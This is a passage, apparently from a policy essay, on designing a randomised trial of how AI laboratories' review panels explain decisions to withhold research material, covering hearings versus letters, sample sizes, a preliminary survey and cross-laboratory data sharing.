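A hearing is harder to test than a letter, because it may change the decision. Authors who persuade the panel to drop its objection will naturally accept the result. The trial should therefore randomise papers once the panel has reached a draft decision, follow every paper regardless of the final decision, and report how many in each group were eventually published. Independent experts who don't know which authors had a hearing should also judge whether the final decisions were safe, because otherwise a panel that gave in to everyone would appear successful.

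The laboratories could test both features, a hearing and a detailed letter, on the same 300 papers. Researchers would get both for a quarter of the papers, only the hearing for another quarter, only the letter for another, and neither for the rest. The laboratories could then assess each feature by comparing the 150 papers that had it with the 150 that didn't. This works if neither feature changes the effect of the other, but 300 papers would be too few to show whether the letter helps mainly those who have had a hearing.

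Testing effects on evasion would need a much larger trial because evasion is presumably less common. The laboratories would need about 430 contested papers in each group, or more than 14 years' worth at one laboratory, to show that detailed reasons halve the share of authors who later post withheld material, from 10% to 5%. A quicker first step would be to show several hundred AI researchers an invented decision, varying the reasons and procedures, and ask how they would respond. They would lose nothing by claiming to accept the decision, so this survey could eliminate weak ideas but couldn't replace the trial.

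Competing laboratories could take part in the trial without showing each other any papers, because each could send an outside statistician only the group, the type of decision and the author's answers. The trial would be research on people, so an ethics board might have to approve it first.
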